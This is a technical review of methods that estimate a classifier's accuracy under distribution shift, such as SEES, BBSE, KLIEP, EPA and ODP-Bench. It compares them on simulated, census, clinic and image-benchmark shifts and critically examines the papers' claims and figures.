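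| | Share in source | Share in target | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older, positive | 40% of older people | 80% | 2 |
| Older, negative | 60% of older people | 20% | 0.33 |
| Younger, positive | 40% of younger people | 50% | 1.25 |
| Younger, negative | 60% of younger people | 50% | 0.83 |

The shifted feature, age, is hard to spot because the number of older people did not change. The distributions of most other features did change, because people who test positive have different symptoms. Someone comparing the features one at a time would therefore suspect nearly every feature except age. SEES-d correctly identified age.

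| Method | Mean squared error of the weights | Estimated accuracy gap, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| True value | | 15.5 |
| SEES-d | 0.002 | 16.7 |
| SEES-c | 0.003 | 18.4 |
| BBSE | 0.144 | 26.3 |
| KLIEP | 0.573 | 1.58 |
| DLU | 0.320 | 0.38 |

BBSE assumes label shift and KLIEP covariate shift. DLU weights the source using a classifier trained on the combined source and target data.

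A simplified example shows why BBSE overestimates the accuracy gap while KLIEP detects almost none of it. Suppose a classifier flags 60% of older positives, 30% of younger positives and 10% of negatives of any age. Its accuracy is 72% on the source and 63% on the target, a gap of 9 points.

BBSE doesn't account for age, so it assumes that the classifier flags 45% of positive people in the target, as it does in the source. But most positive people in the target are older, and the classifier flags older positive people more often than younger ones. It flags 35% of the target overall, so BBSE estimates that (0.35 − 0.10)/(0.45 − 0.10) = 71% of people are positive, when the true share is 65%. BBSE therefore predicts an accuracy of 58% and a gap of 14 points. In the real case, where the true share was also 65%, the error in BBSE's weights implies that it estimated the share at about 76%.

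Assuming covariate shift leads to the opposite mistake. KLIEP can give more weight to flagged people, who have become more common, but it assumes that a person of a given age and prediction is as likely to be positive as before. Among older people whom the classifier doesn't flag, 23% were positive in the source and 64% are in the target. Weighting on age and prediction gives an estimated accuracy of 72.3%, almost the same as in the source. In the COVID-19 case, KLIEP's weights were worse than no weighting, since a weight of 1 for everyone would have had a mean squared error of only 0.354.

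Applying BBSE to each age group separately gives the right answer. The classifier flags 50% of older people in the target, so (0.50 − 0.10)/(0.60 − 0.10) = 80% of them are positive. It flags 20% of younger people, so (0.20 − 0.10)/(0.30 − 0.10) = 50% of them are positive. These shares give an accuracy of 63%.

The estimates also vary from sample to sample. When Chen and colleagues repeated the case study 200 times, SEES-d's estimate had a variance of 0.0033. That is a standard deviation of 5.7 points, which is large for a gap of 15.5 points, although they call the variance small. SEES-c's standard deviation was 0.4 points.

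They also used the COVID-19 data to compare three kinds of shift. Taking the square root of the squared errors they report gives errors in percentage points:

| Method | Label shift | Covariate shift in age | Joint shift in age and label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEES-c | 2.2 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| SEES-d | 2.0 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| BBSE | 2.0 | 17.9 | 11.6 |
| KLIEP | 6.7 | 2.8 | 13.9 |
| DLU | 5.4 | 1.0 | 15.8 |

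SEES never did very badly, whereas each of the other methods failed on at least one kind of shift. But a user who knew the kind of shift could sometimes do better with a simpler method, such as DLU under covariate shift. In another experiment, on three datasets, both versions of SEES did slightly worse than BBSE when only the labels shifted. Chen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off for allowing for more kinds of shift.

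SEES's errors often grew when one, two or three features shifted together with the labels, because it had more weights to estimate from the same 10,000 examples. SEES-d was not very sensitive to m. When three features had shifted, its error was nearly the same for any m from 2 to 5. The error rose more at smaller or larger values, because a small m rules out the true shift and a large m allows several different shifts to fit the data.

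### Shifts between states and years

The shifts above are simulated, so the assumption holds by construction. Chen and colleagues also tested SEES on United States census data. In the EMPLOY task, the model predicts whether a person has a job, and in INCOME, whether a person earns more than $50,000. For both tasks, the source and target data come from different states (EMPLOY also includes Puerto Rico). In INSURANCE, the model predicts whether a person in Iowa has health insurance, and the source and target data come from different years.

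| Root mean square error of the accuracy gap, in percentage points | BBSE | KLIEP | SEES-c | SEES-d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EMPLOY, gradient boosting | 5.2 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| EMPLOY, neural network | 6.2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| EMPLOY, decision tree | 5.7 | 5.7 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| INCOME, gradient boosting | 3.0 | 3.4 | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| INCOME, neural network | 9.8 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 6.4 |
| INCOME, decision tree | 3.0 | 3.8 | 2.4 | 2.9 |
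| INSURANCE, gradient boosting | 2.1 | 5.0 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| INSURANCE, neural network | 10.8 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 4.7 |
| INSURANCE, decision tree | 2.4 | 5.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

SEES-c had a lower error than BBSE and KLIEP in every row, but SEES-d had a slightly higher error than BBSE on INSURANCE for gradient boosting (2.20 against 2.10) and the decision tree, and a higher error than KLIEP on EMPLOY for the neural network.

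Chen and colleagues say that SEES reduces the error by up to 66%. That figure compares SEES-c with KLIEP on INSURANCE with gradient boosting. BBSE is the better baseline there, and the reduction compared with it is 19%. With gradient boosting on the other datasets, the reduction compared with the better baseline is 44% on EMPLOY and 37% on INCOME. These results suggest that sparse joint shift is a useful approximation for some census data, but not that only a few features changed. The table has no baseline that assumes unchanged accuracy, so readers can't tell from it how much any of the methods improves on that assumption.

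### Tasche's analysis

*Sparse Joint Shift in Multinomial Classification* (Tasche, 2023) examines the theory in the most detail. It generalises the correction that EM applies to a classifier's probabilities by calculating the ratio of target to source class frequencies within each group instead of over the whole dataset. Suppose the COVID-19 model gives an older person and a younger person each a 50% probability of being positive. For the older person, the ratios are 2 for the positive class and 0.33 for the negative class, so the corrected probability is 86%. For the younger person, they are 1.25 and 0.83, which gives 60%.

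Tasche also restates the condition for a unique answer in terms of a confusion matrix. Only one target distribution is possible if a classifier's confusion matrix can be inverted within every group that the true and rival sets of features define. This condition is easier to interpret than linear independence, and an accurate classifier is likely to satisfy it. For two classes, he says it is enough that the remaining features add some information about the label, but they must do so in every group. If fever were related to influenza only in older patients, the share of younger patients with influenza would remain unknown.

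He also shows that if a shift is a sparse joint shift for one set of features, it is one for every larger set that contains those features. For example, treating both age and gender as shifted can never fit the COVID-19 data worse than treating only age as shifted. We therefore cannot tell from the fit alone which features are responsible.

SEES-c chooses features by how well they fit the target inputs, with a penalty on the number of features. Tasche objects that a good fit does not show that the assumption is right, since ordinary covariate shift always fits the target inputs exactly. He suggests keeping all the features except the one that contributes least, because the nesting result means that any sparser shift is still included.

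That fix avoids leaving out a shifted feature, but it loses most of the benefits of sparsity. With ten yes-or-no features and two classes, treating nine features as shifted requires 1,024 weights. Any two different sets of nine together include all ten features, so the theorem no longer guarantees a unique answer. A list of nine features also explains very little about the shift.

SEES-d compares candidate sets using scores computed on different data, which Tasche calls "comparing apples to pears". The score for age uses pairs of features that include age, and the score for gender uses pairs that include gender. If the assumption holds exactly, the true set scores zero and the comparison is harmless. If it holds only approximately, SEES-d may choose a set because its pairs are easier to match.

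He proposes a simpler calculation that uses only the shifted features and the predicted class, which amounts to applying BBSE within each group, as in the simplified classifier above. But this calculation has as many equations as unknowns, so nearly every choice of features fits perfectly, and users can't choose among them by comparing fit. The method suits a user who already knows which features shifted. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) describes identifying them as an open research problem.

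Tasche also relates sparse joint shift to covariate shift through a third property, which is that the remaining features keep their distribution given the shifted ones, without conditioning on the labels. This property can be checked with unlabelled data. If it holds, then, under a condition like the one on the confusion matrix, sparse joint shift and covariate shift either both hold or both fail, and he recommends assuming covariate shift because it is easier to work with. The property alone doesn't show that either shift holds. In the COVID-19 case the property fails, because symptoms became more common among people of the same age.

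### A later test on 292 shifts

*Entropic Projection Alignment* (Amoukou, Albini and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method called EPA and compares it with SEES. EPA divides each feature and the model's predictions into ten ranges, then reweights the source examples so that the share in each range matches the target. It chooses the weights closest to equal that achieve this match.

Researchers at J.P. Morgan split three tabular datasets, on income, credit and health, by one feature at a time, for example at the median age. The source was one part plus 10% of the other, and the target was the remaining 90%. This produced 292 sparse covariate shifts. For joint shifts, they also set the share of positive labels to 20% in the source and 50% in the target. A third test used census data from different states and years.

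These shifts are difficult because, with a split into equal halves, only one in 11 source examples resembles the target. Those examples need a weight of 11, and all the others need a weight of 0.

The table covers some of the shifts that made the model worse. Error here is the average difference between the model's predicted probability and the true label (0 or 1), multiplied by 100.

| Shift, and how much it raised the model's error | EPA | SEES-c | SEES-d | Source-versus-target classifier |
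|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse covariate, up to 10.6 points | 1.4 | 1.2 | 5.3 | 2.8 |
| Sparse covariate, 10.6 to 21.1 points | 0.9 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 2.6 |
| Sparse joint, 14.6 to 20.9 points | 3.4 | 2.9 | 4.8 | 9.8 |
| Sparse joint, 27.2 to 33.6 points | 6.4 | 22.2 | 23.5 | 24.9 |
| Census, 24.0 to 33.8 points | 5.5 | 18.6 | 16.3 | 16.7 |

SEES-c was about as good as EPA in the first three rows. But both versions of SEES missed most of the deterioration under the largest joint shifts, the kind of change they were designed for. On the census data in the last row, they did no better overall than the simple classifier, which assumes covariate shift.

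Amoukou and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, although they used the original SEES code. EPA's success is also hard to explain in theory. Its weights depend only on the inputs, so they could not match the COVID-19 weights, which differ between positive and negative people of the same age. Its error bound is useful only if some single model is accurate on both the source and the target. The low errors under joint shift may therefore not carry over to other data.

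The test also measured how often each method identified the feature that had caused the shift. Among the sparse covariate shifts that lowered the error by up to 7.5 points, SEES-c was right 60% of the time and SEES-d 29%. Among the joint shifts in the table's third row, the figures were 83% and 23%. SEES-d did worse even though it is the version with a proof that it finds the right features. The proof assumes large samples but doesn't specify how large they must be for a particular dataset. SEES-c was much slower, averaging 448 seconds against 17 for SEES-d and 5 for EPA.

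### What counts as a feature in images and text

All of these experiments use tables whose columns have a meaning, such as age or state. Amoukou and colleagues explicitly limit their method to such data. An image classifier's features are pixels, and a common change such as dimmer lighting alters all of them. Such a change is therefore not a sparse shift in the pixels, although a person would say that only one thing had changed.

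Chen and colleagues suggest that sparse covariate shift also covers adversarial patches, which are small areas of an image altered to mislead a classifier, but it does so only in special cases. Suppose someone puts a white sticker in the corner of every target photograph. The definition requires these photographs to look, apart from the corner, like source photographs with a white corner. If those source photographs mostly show snow, the target photographs don't meet this condition, because they show all kinds of scenes. The failed database join in the music-streaming example violated the covariate shift assumption in the same way, by giving ordinary users a value that had previously marked inactive ones.

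Tasche's definition is more flexible because it allows a shift in any function of the features, such as an image's average brightness. In that example, images of the same class and brightness must have the same distribution in source and target. Someone still has to choose the function, as Mandoline's users choose their slices.

Shifts in text are also rarely sparse in terms of words, because a new topic changes the frequency of many of them, but they may be sparse in terms of information stored with the text. Chen and colleagues give the example of an app that filters toxic messages using their content and details about the sender. After a disappointing football match, both the number of messages and the share that are toxic may rise in some places. If the wording of toxic messages and of harmless ones stays the same within each place, the shift involves only location and the label. The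 assumption fails if people also start using new insults about the match, because the wording of toxic messages then changes too.

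## Choosing an assumption and checking it

Only half of the patients in the clinic's new batch have a fever. This has several possible explanations, and the fever rule has a different accuracy under each.

| What happened | What stayed the same | Accuracy of the fever rule |
|---|---|---|
| The influenza season ended | Symptoms of patients with and without influenza | 66% |
| A triage desk sent nearly half of the feverish patients elsewhere | The chance of influenza, given fever or no fever | 77.5% |
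| Software lost 23% of the temperature readings and recorded "no fever" instead | The patients themselves | 69.2% |
| A new strain caused a fever in only 60% of cases | The share of patients with influenza | 60% |

Nobody can tell these events apart from the share of fevers. But the clinic's staff would know about a triage desk, and the software's logs might show the lost readings. The choice of assumption should therefore start with how the data arise. Later steps can test it:

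| Step | Target labels needed | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ask how the data arise and what could have changed | None | People who know the data |
| 2. Reproduce known recording faults on the source data | None | Logs of the data pipeline |
| 3. Estimate accuracy once under covariate shift and once under label shift | None | Labelled source data |
| 4. Compare the class frequencies that different classifiers imply | None | Classifiers that use different features |
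| 5. Measure accuracy on a random target sample | About 200 | Someone to label it |
| 6. Measure covariate shift and concept shift separately | None for covariate shift, a labelled sample for concept shift | A measure of distance between inputs |

### How the data arise

A common rule is to choose the assumption by the direction of cause and effect. According to *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, covariate shift is typical of tasks that predict effects from causes, and label shift is typical of tasks that predict causes from effects. A bank predicts repayment from income, which affects whether people can repay, so covariate shift is a natural first guess. The clinic predicts influenza from fever, which influenza causes, so the first guess there would be label shift.

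The rule can mislead because a shift also depends on how examples get into the data. When the triage desk selects patients by fever, the feverish patients who remain are as likely to have influenza as before, so this is covariate shift even though influenza causes the fever. Selecting examples by their label produces label shift. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* gives the case of developers who randomly remove examples of the most common class to make training easier. They know the original class frequencies, so they may not need to estimate those of the target.

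Many models use both causes and effects of the label they predict. For example, age affects the risk of influenza, and influenza causes fever. If the age mix and the influenza rate both change, but symptoms stay the same for patients of a given age and diagnosis, the change is a sparse joint shift.

### Faults in the recorded data

Leest and colleagues found that importance weighting failed after a faulty database join. They also tested an estimator that makes the opposite assumption, that the people are the same and have only been recorded differently. It pairs source examples with target inputs and keeps the source labels. Its estimates of F1 were off by an average of 0.05 after the faulty join, but by 0.41 when users became less active. When both changes happened together, the error was 0.36 for pairing and 0.11 for importance weighting, compared with 0.06 for assuming no change.

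Their own method handles the two changes separately. It uses the pipeline's logs, such as a record of which joins failed, to reproduce the fault on labelled source data. It then weights the source examples using only variables that the fault did not affect, and measures the model's performance on the weighted examples. For the lost temperature readings, the clinic would change a random 23% of its source readings to "no fever", which lowers the fever rule's accuracy from 75% to 69.2%. If the patients' ages had also changed, it would then weight the source patients by age.

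Leest and colleagues tested the method on real datasets with simulated faults. The table shows the results for missing values. The first column covers the 12 publicly available datasets from the TableShift benchmark.

| Average error of the accuracy estimate, in percentage points | TableShift | Music subscribers | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assuming no change | 3.38 | 13.45 | 6.71 |
| Importance weighting | 2.55 | 4.87 | 1.80 |
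| Pairing | 5.79 | 6.27 | 1.61 |
| Reproducing the fault and weighting | 1.70 | 2.95 | 1.46 |

The combined method had the lowest error in all three columns, but these experiments assumed that the user had identified every fault correctly. In a separate test with four simultaneous faults, its error fell as the user identified more of them.

The method also assumes that, given the variables used for weighting, the distribution of everything else, including the label, stays the same. In a 12-week illustration with the music subscribers, the method missed a sharp fall in performance in week 8, when the share of users leaving nearly doubled. Leest and colleagues did not establish the cause.

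### Two estimates of the same accuracy

If the clinic finds no fault in the logs, it can estimate accuracy under both popular assumptions. Importance weighting gives 77.5% and BBSE gives 66%, so the result depends heavily on the assumption. The true accuracy may also fall outside the range between the two estimates, as it does with the new strain, where it is 60%.

The gap can also be small when both estimates are wrong. If the fever rule were right for 75% of each class, both methods would estimate 75% accuracy for any batch, even one in which a new strain made the rule miss most cases.

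Figures from outside the clinic can sometimes help to choose between the estimates. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* proves that knowing a two-class classifier's accuracy separately for its positive and negative predictions is enough to calculate the class frequencies. The patients with influenza are those whom the rule correctly flags plus those whom it wrongly clears. The 77.5% estimate therefore implies that 0.5 × 69.2% + 0.5 × 14.3% = 41.8% of the new patients have influenza, whereas the 66% estimate implies 20%. If public-health figures for similar patients show about 20%, that is evidence against covariate shift, while a figure of 50% would be evidence against both assumptions.

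### Which predictors to run

Moreo also compared accuracy predictors under both kinds of shift. For covariate shift, he used film reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes and business reviews from Yelp. He trained three language models, BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa, to recognise positive reviews from one site. He then tested them on 100 samples of 250 reviews, gradually replacing reviews from that site with reviews from another. Six pairs of sites and three models gave 18 combinations.

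For label shift, he used ten tabular datasets of 1,473 to 5,473 examples each. He paired each dataset with four classifiers (logistic regression, naive Bayes, k-nearest neighbours and a small neural network), which made 40 combinations. He again drew 100 test samples of 250 examples for each combination, choosing the share of positive examples at random between 0% and 100%.

The table averages the errors the paper lists for these combinations. It also gives each method's average rank among all the methods tested, where a lower rank is better.

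| | Covariate shift: error, in points | Covariate shift: rank among 14 | Label shift: error, in points | Label shift: rank among 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy, unadjusted | 5.0 | 6.18 | about 11 | 7.15 |
| ATC | 3.8 | 5.03 | 7.9 | 5.65 |
| DoC | 3.7 | 4.70 | 4.8 | 4.17 |
| LEAP | 4.9 | 6.13 | 4.7 | 4.05 |

Under covariate shift, DoC and ATC, which both rely on the classifier's confidence, were among the best methods, with no statistically significant difference between them. LEAP, which assumes label shift, did no better there than the naive baseline of reporting the source accuracy. Under label shift, LEAP ranked first and DoC was close behind.

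Most of the benefit under covariate shift came from the models trained on Yelp. For these, the average error was 8.4 points for the baseline, 5.2 for DoC and 4.6 for ATC. For models trained on film reviews, the error was 3.2 points for the baseline, 3.0 for DoC and 3.4 for ATC, so a user would have gained almost nothing from either method. None of the methods fully compensated for the strongest covariate shifts.

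Averages also hide failures that depend on the classifier. Under label shift, ATC's error was 12.9 points for k-nearest neighbours and between 5.0 and 7.3 for the other classifiers. The nearest-neighbour classifier used ten neighbours, so its probabilities could take only 11 values, and ATC needs finely graded confidence to set its threshold. LEAP's largest error was 32.5 points, for naive Bayes on a yeast dataset. Class frequencies estimated by counting that classifier's predictions were off by about 51 points on average, which suggests that the classifier put almost every example in the same class.

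DoC did well under both shifts, but this does not show that it works without an assumption. Moreo used a version that learns how average confidence relates to accuracy from 100 samples of labelled source data. He varied the class frequencies in these samples for the label shift test and drew the samples at random for the covariate shift test. This gave DoC information about the kind of shift in advance, which Moreo accepts may have been an advantage.

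The covariate shift test also covered only cases where the class frequencies hardly changed, because half of the reviews on every site were positive. The results may not carry over to a case like the triage desk, where covariate shift lowers the share of patients with influenza from 50% to 41.8%.

Moreo ran a similar comparison of methods that estimate class frequencies, and their rankings under the two shifts were almost reversed. González and colleagues found no method of this kind that could handle every shift they simulated. A user who is unsure of the shift therefore still has to choose an assumption, rather than simply pick the method with the best average performance.

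### Tasche's check for label shift

Under label shift, any classifier whose predictions depend on the label can be used to estimate the class frequencies. In *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift*, Tasche points out that different classifiers should therefore give the same estimates, apart from sampling error. If they don't, the label-shift assumption is doubtful.

In the earlier batch, half of the patients have a fever and 55% have a cough. In the source data, 80% of patients with influenza have a cough, as do 30% of those without it. If these rates also hold in the batch, the rule that predicts influenza from a cough gives an estimate that (0.55 − 0.30)/(0.80 − 0.30) = 50% of the patients have influenza. The fever rule gives 20%. With 1,000 source patients and 1,000 new ones, the difference between these estimates has a standard error of about 6 percentage points, so chance is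 very unlikely to explain a gap of 30 points.

The check doesn't show which estimate is right, because a new strain or more coughing among people without influenza could produce the same batch. Sampling error can also produce a large disagreement if one of the classifiers is weak. The classifier that flags 55% of influenza patients and 50% of the others would give an estimate with a standard error of more than 30 percentage points.

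Even a single classifier can reveal a problem. Under label shift, the share of patients with a fever must stay between 40% (if nobody has influenza) and 90% (if everyone does). If it fell to 30%, the formula would give an influenza rate of −20%. Tasche attributes such results either to a different kind of shift or to inaccurate estimates of how the classifier behaves on the source data. Software that replaces negative values with zero hides the problem.

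Some methods for label shift can still work when the check fails. Tasche describes a wider family of shifts in which p(x|y) changes, but the ratio of p(x|y=1) to p(x|y=0) stays the same for each input. EM still finds the correct class frequencies under such a shift, but BBSE may not.

Passing the check does not prove label shift. Two classifiers that both use only fever will always agree, so the check needs classifiers that rely on different features. Even then, it cannot detect some changes. Suppose half of the new patients have a milder strain of influenza and the rest have no influenza. Of the mild cases, 40% look like ordinary influenza, and the other 60% have the same symptoms as patients without influenza. The batch then has the same mix of symptoms as if 20% of patients had ordinary influenza, so every classifier leads to an estimate of 20%. BBSE would estimate the fever rule's accuracy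 at 66%, but its true accuracy would be 60%.

### What a small labelled sample adds

A random sample of labelled target examples measures accuracy without any assumption about the shift. If the classifier is right for 70% of 200 such examples, the 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3/200) = 0.064,

or about 6 points either way. This is enough to separate the clinic's two estimates, which are 11.5 points apart. If the clinic chose whichever estimate was closer to the sample result, it would choose wrongly less than 5% of the time, provided that one of them was correct. With 50 labels the margin would be about 13 points, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 900.

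Fewer labels can be enough to choose between the two assumptions. Among new patients with a fever, 69% have influenza under covariate shift and 36% under label shift, so diagnosing 25 of them would distinguish the two assumptions about as well as diagnosing 200 patients chosen at random.

But this shortcut fails if neither assumption is true. With the new strain, 60% of feverish patients have influenza, which is closer to 69% than to 36%, so the clinic would choose covariate shift. It would then report an accuracy of 77.5%, when the true accuracy is 60%. A random sample of 200 would usually rule out 77.5%, although it could not reliably distinguish 60% from 66%.

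The sample must be random. If the clinic labels only the patients whom clinicians choose to test, the result may not represent the others.

### Measuring the two kinds of change

Target labels can also help explain why accuracy changed. If p(y|x) has changed, reweighting the old labels cannot correct the model, which may need new labels. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (Chen and Xia, 2026) measures the change in p(y|x) separately from the change in inputs. Earlier definitions of concept shift compare source and target labels at the same input, which is impossible for inputs that occur in only one of the two distributions.

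Their method, DataShifts, pairs source and target examples so that the average distance between paired inputs is as small as possible, apart from a small smoothing term. This distance measures covariate shift and requires no labels. The average difference between the label distributions of paired inputs measures concept shift, so it requires labels from both source and target. Chen and Xia prove that

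target error ≤ source error + a × covariate shift + b × concept shift,

where a and b depend on how quickly the model's output and the loss can change. The result is an upper limit on the error, which may be well above the error itself.

In the clinic example, ignoring the smoothing term, the covariate shift is 0.15 whether accuracy is 77.5% or 66%, because the share of fevers falls by 15 points in both cases. The concept shift is 0.08 in the first case and 0.30 in the second. It is above zero in the first case, even though p(y|x) has not changed, because some source patients with a fever have to be paired with new patients without one.

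In practice, DataShifts compares individual labels instead of label distributions, so it counts ordinary uncertainty as concept shift when an input can have more than one label. With large samples from the clinic, it would report about 0.36 if nothing had changed, 0.39 under covariate shift and 0.44 under label shift. Chen and Xia prove a limit on this bias and argue that it is small when the inputs predict the labels well. A user can estimate the bias by splitting the source data in half and comparing the two halves.

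Chen and Xia tested the method on predicting the heat stability of enzymes. They trained a neural network on 60 enzyme families and applied it to another 120. The upper limit was generally slightly above the measured error, and a large part of it came from concept shift. On PACS, a set of images in different artistic styles, the limit was much further above the measured error, though it still followed the changes in error during training.

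## How predictors perform on different kinds of real shift

Moreo's comparison covered two kinds of shift, and most other tests of these predictors used only a few datasets. The much broader ODP-Bench, which Yu and colleagues published in October 2025, compares ten predictors on 29 target datasets (27 of images and two of text) using 1,444 trained models.

### What the benchmark measures

For each target dataset, ODP-Bench reports how well every predictor ranks a pool of models. For targets derived from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the pool is 109 publicly available models with different architectures. Some earlier papers compared only models that shared an architecture, and mostly found correlations above 0.95. Ranking a mixed pool is harder, but it is closer to the choice developers face.

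The ten predictors are ATC, DoC, COT, COTT, nuclear norm, MaNo, neighbourhood invariance, agreement between models, the dispersion score and meta-distribution energy (MDE). The dispersion score measures how far apart the predicted classes lie in the classifier's internal features. Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024) proposed MDE, a summary of the logits, in *Energy-based Automated Model Evaluation*.

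MDE's score usually falls as accuracy rises. Peng and colleagues use a fitted line to convert the score to an accuracy, so the direction doesn't affect their results. ODP-Bench correlates the raw score with accuracy, and the correlation is negative on 23 of the 29 datasets. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of small corrupted photographs, it is −0.832, which lowers the average over the ten predictors from 0.91 to 0.75. Reversing the sign on every dataset would make the correlation negative on the other six, where it is now positive.

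### Rank correlation, R² and accuracy

Many papers in this field report R², the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight line through the scores accounts for. Yu and colleagues prefer rank correlation and give three cases where the two measures disagree:

| Predictor and target | R² | Rank correlation | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaNo on photographs from OfficeHome | 0.912 | 0.475 | A few very inaccurate models dominate the fit |
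| MDE on paintings from PACS | 0.881 | −0.911 | R² ignores the direction of the relationship |
| Dispersion on product images from OfficeHome | 0.475 | 0.793 | Scores rise with accuracy, but along a curve |

A weakness of rank correlation is that it gives the worst models in the pool as much influence as the best. ImageNet-A consists of photographs that an earlier model misclassified, and most models do badly on it. MaNo's rank correlation there was only 0.417, yet nine of the eleven models it ranked highest were among the actual best eleven. (The benchmark's main table gives 0.209 for the same predictor and dataset, and the paper does not explain the difference.) ATC showed the reverse pattern on one part of NICO++, a dataset of objects in different surroundings. Its rank correlation was 0.952 across all the models but 0.455 among the ten it ranked highest.

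Rank correlation also doesn't measure the size of the errors. Suppose three models have accuracies of 40%, 50% and 60% on the target data, and a predictor estimates 80%, 85% and 90%. The rank correlation is 1, but every estimate is at least 30 points too high.

Yu and colleagues found signs of this gap in their own data. Agreement between models equals accuracy if the models' combined predictions are calibrated for each class. Calibration was much worse on RxRx1 (cell images from different laboratory batches) than on ImageNet-R (art, cartoons and toys). But agreement ranked the models better on RxRx1, with a correlation of 0.979 against 0.926 on ImageNet-R. The benchmark does not report errors in estimated accuracy.

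### Results by the cause of the shift

ODP-Bench labels each dataset with the cause of its shift, such as a change of style or camera location, and calls a predictor effective if its correlation exceeds 0.7. For each of the main causes, the table shows the datasets with the highest and lowest average correlation, with the number of effective predictors in brackets.

| Cause | Highest average | Lowest average |
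|---|---|---|
| Artificial corruption | CIFAR-10-C, 0.75 (9) | TinyImageNet-C, 0.47 (2) |
| Background | NICO++, 0.71 (9) | Waterbirds, 0.06 (1) |
| Style | OfficeHome, 0.63 (5) | DomainNet, 0.45 (2) |
| Camera location | ObjectNet, 0.62 (5) | TerraInc, 0.16 (0) |
| Data collection | ImageNet-V2, 0.57 (5) | Camelyon17, 0.19 (2) |
| Demographics | CivilComments, 0.12 (2) | CheXpert, −0.25 (1) |

(The paper counts three effective predictors on CivilComments, but only two of the correlations it lists exceed 0.7.)

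Yu and colleagues conclude that current predictors work on artificial corruptions, which earlier papers tested most, but generally fail on natural shifts. The averages support this only loosely, since nine predictors were effective on NICO++, which contains ordinary photographs, and only two on the artificially corrupted TinyImageNet-C. The low number on TinyImageNet-C may be partly due to severity, because the benchmark used only the strongest of five levels for the corrupted versions of ImageNet.

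The cause of a shift is a poor guide to whether a predictor will work. Datasets labelled as background changes produced both one of the best results and one of the worst. Five predictors were effective on one of these datasets, ObjectNet, but none was effective on two others, TerraInc and iWildCam, which contain wildlife photographs from cameras in new locations.

Agreement was effective on 20 of the 29 datasets, ATC on 19 and COTT on 18. Neighbourhood invariance was effective on 15 of the 27 image datasets. None of the other six predictors was effective on more than seven datasets. Even the most effective predictors failed severely on some datasets. For example, agreement had a correlation of −0.637 on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from different hospitals.

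The benchmark does not report results for the simplest ranking, which orders the models by their source accuracy. Comparing COT with COTT, which uses the measured source error while COT does not, suggests that this ranking would be a strong competitor. On ImageNet-V2, whose creators tried to repeat ImageNet's original collection process, COTT reached 0.986 and COT 0.357. On ImageNet-R, COTT reached 0.885 and COT 0.404. Much of COTT's success, and perhaps ATC's, may therefore come from using information about which models were more accurate on the source data.

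### Why NICO++ was easy

Accuracy was easy to predict on NICO++, although Yu and colleagues had expected the dataset's varied backgrounds to make it hard. They suggest this is because the shift is mainly covariate, with little change in p(y|x). As evidence they cite *NICO++*, by Zhang, He and colleagues, which introduced the dataset and shares four authors with ODP-Bench.

Zhang and colleagues measure covariate shift and concept shift separately. Their measure of covariate shift, in its simplest form, is half the total difference between the two input distributions, so it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. For concept shift, they calculate how often a source rule and a target rule for labelling images disagree. They do this for source images and again for target images, and report the lower and higher results.

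| Dataset | Covariate shift | Concept shift, lower and higher | Average correlation in ODP-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| NICO++ | 0.34 | 0.15 and 0.19 | 0.71 |
| OfficeHome | 0.24 | 0.35 and 0.51 | 0.63 |
| PACS | 0.33 | 0.43 and 0.54 | 0.55 |
| DomainNet | 0.30 | 0.25 and 0.61 | 0.45 |
| VLCS | 0.26 | 0.30 and 0.52 | 0.34 |

NICO++ has the most covariate shift and the least concept shift of the five datasets, which fits the explanation. The other four add little support. DomainNet has the second-lowest concept shift by one measure and the highest by the other. Predictions are worst on VLCS, which doesn't stand out on either measure.

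The measure of concept shift is also questionable. The true labelling rules are unknown, so Zhang and colleagues estimate them with models trained on the source and on the target. In PACS, a horse has the same label in a photograph and a sketch, so p(y|x) hardly changes for a human viewer. But a network trained on photographs may misclassify sketches because it has never seen any, and the measure counts those errors as concept shift. The low figure for NICO++ may therefore mostly show that models transfer well between its backgrounds, which could itself make their accuracy easier to predict.

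*OoD-Bench* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes PACS differently. It distinguishes diversity shift, in which some features occur only in the source or only in the target, from correlation shift, in which the same features have a different relationship to the label. By its measure, diversity shift dominates in PACS, OfficeHome, TerraInc and Camelyon17. Five predictors were effective on PACS and five on OfficeHome, but only two were on Camelyon17 and none on TerraInc, so this distinction does not explain the results either.

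Ye and colleagues assume that class frequencies stay the same, or that reweighting has made them the same. Animal species frequencies probably differ between camera locations. This might contribute to the failures on TerraInc, where COT and COTT had correlations of −0.122 and −0.062, but the benchmark does not test it.

### Targets with only one group

The three datasets for subpopulation shift produced the lowest averages of all. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, define this shift as a change in the proportions of groups whose own distributions stay the same. The groups usually combine a class with another attribute:

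- **Waterbirds** asks whether a bird is a waterbird or a landbird. According to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set are on a water background. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists only 56 waterbirds on land among the 4,795 training images.
- **CelebA** asks whether a celebrity has blond hair. Its 162,770 training images include 22,880 blond women but only 1,387 blond men.
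- **CheXpert** asks whether a chest X-ray shows illness, with race and sex as the other attributes.

In each case, the benchmark's target is a single group on which earlier research had found that models do badly: 642 waterbirds on land, 180 blond men and 661 ill white women. The correlation in training between the label and background or sex, which researchers call spurious, therefore no longer holds.

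Each target also contains only one class, waterbirds in one and blond people in the other. Waterbirds make up 23% of their training set and blond people 15% of theirs, according to *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023). Either change could have caused the failures.

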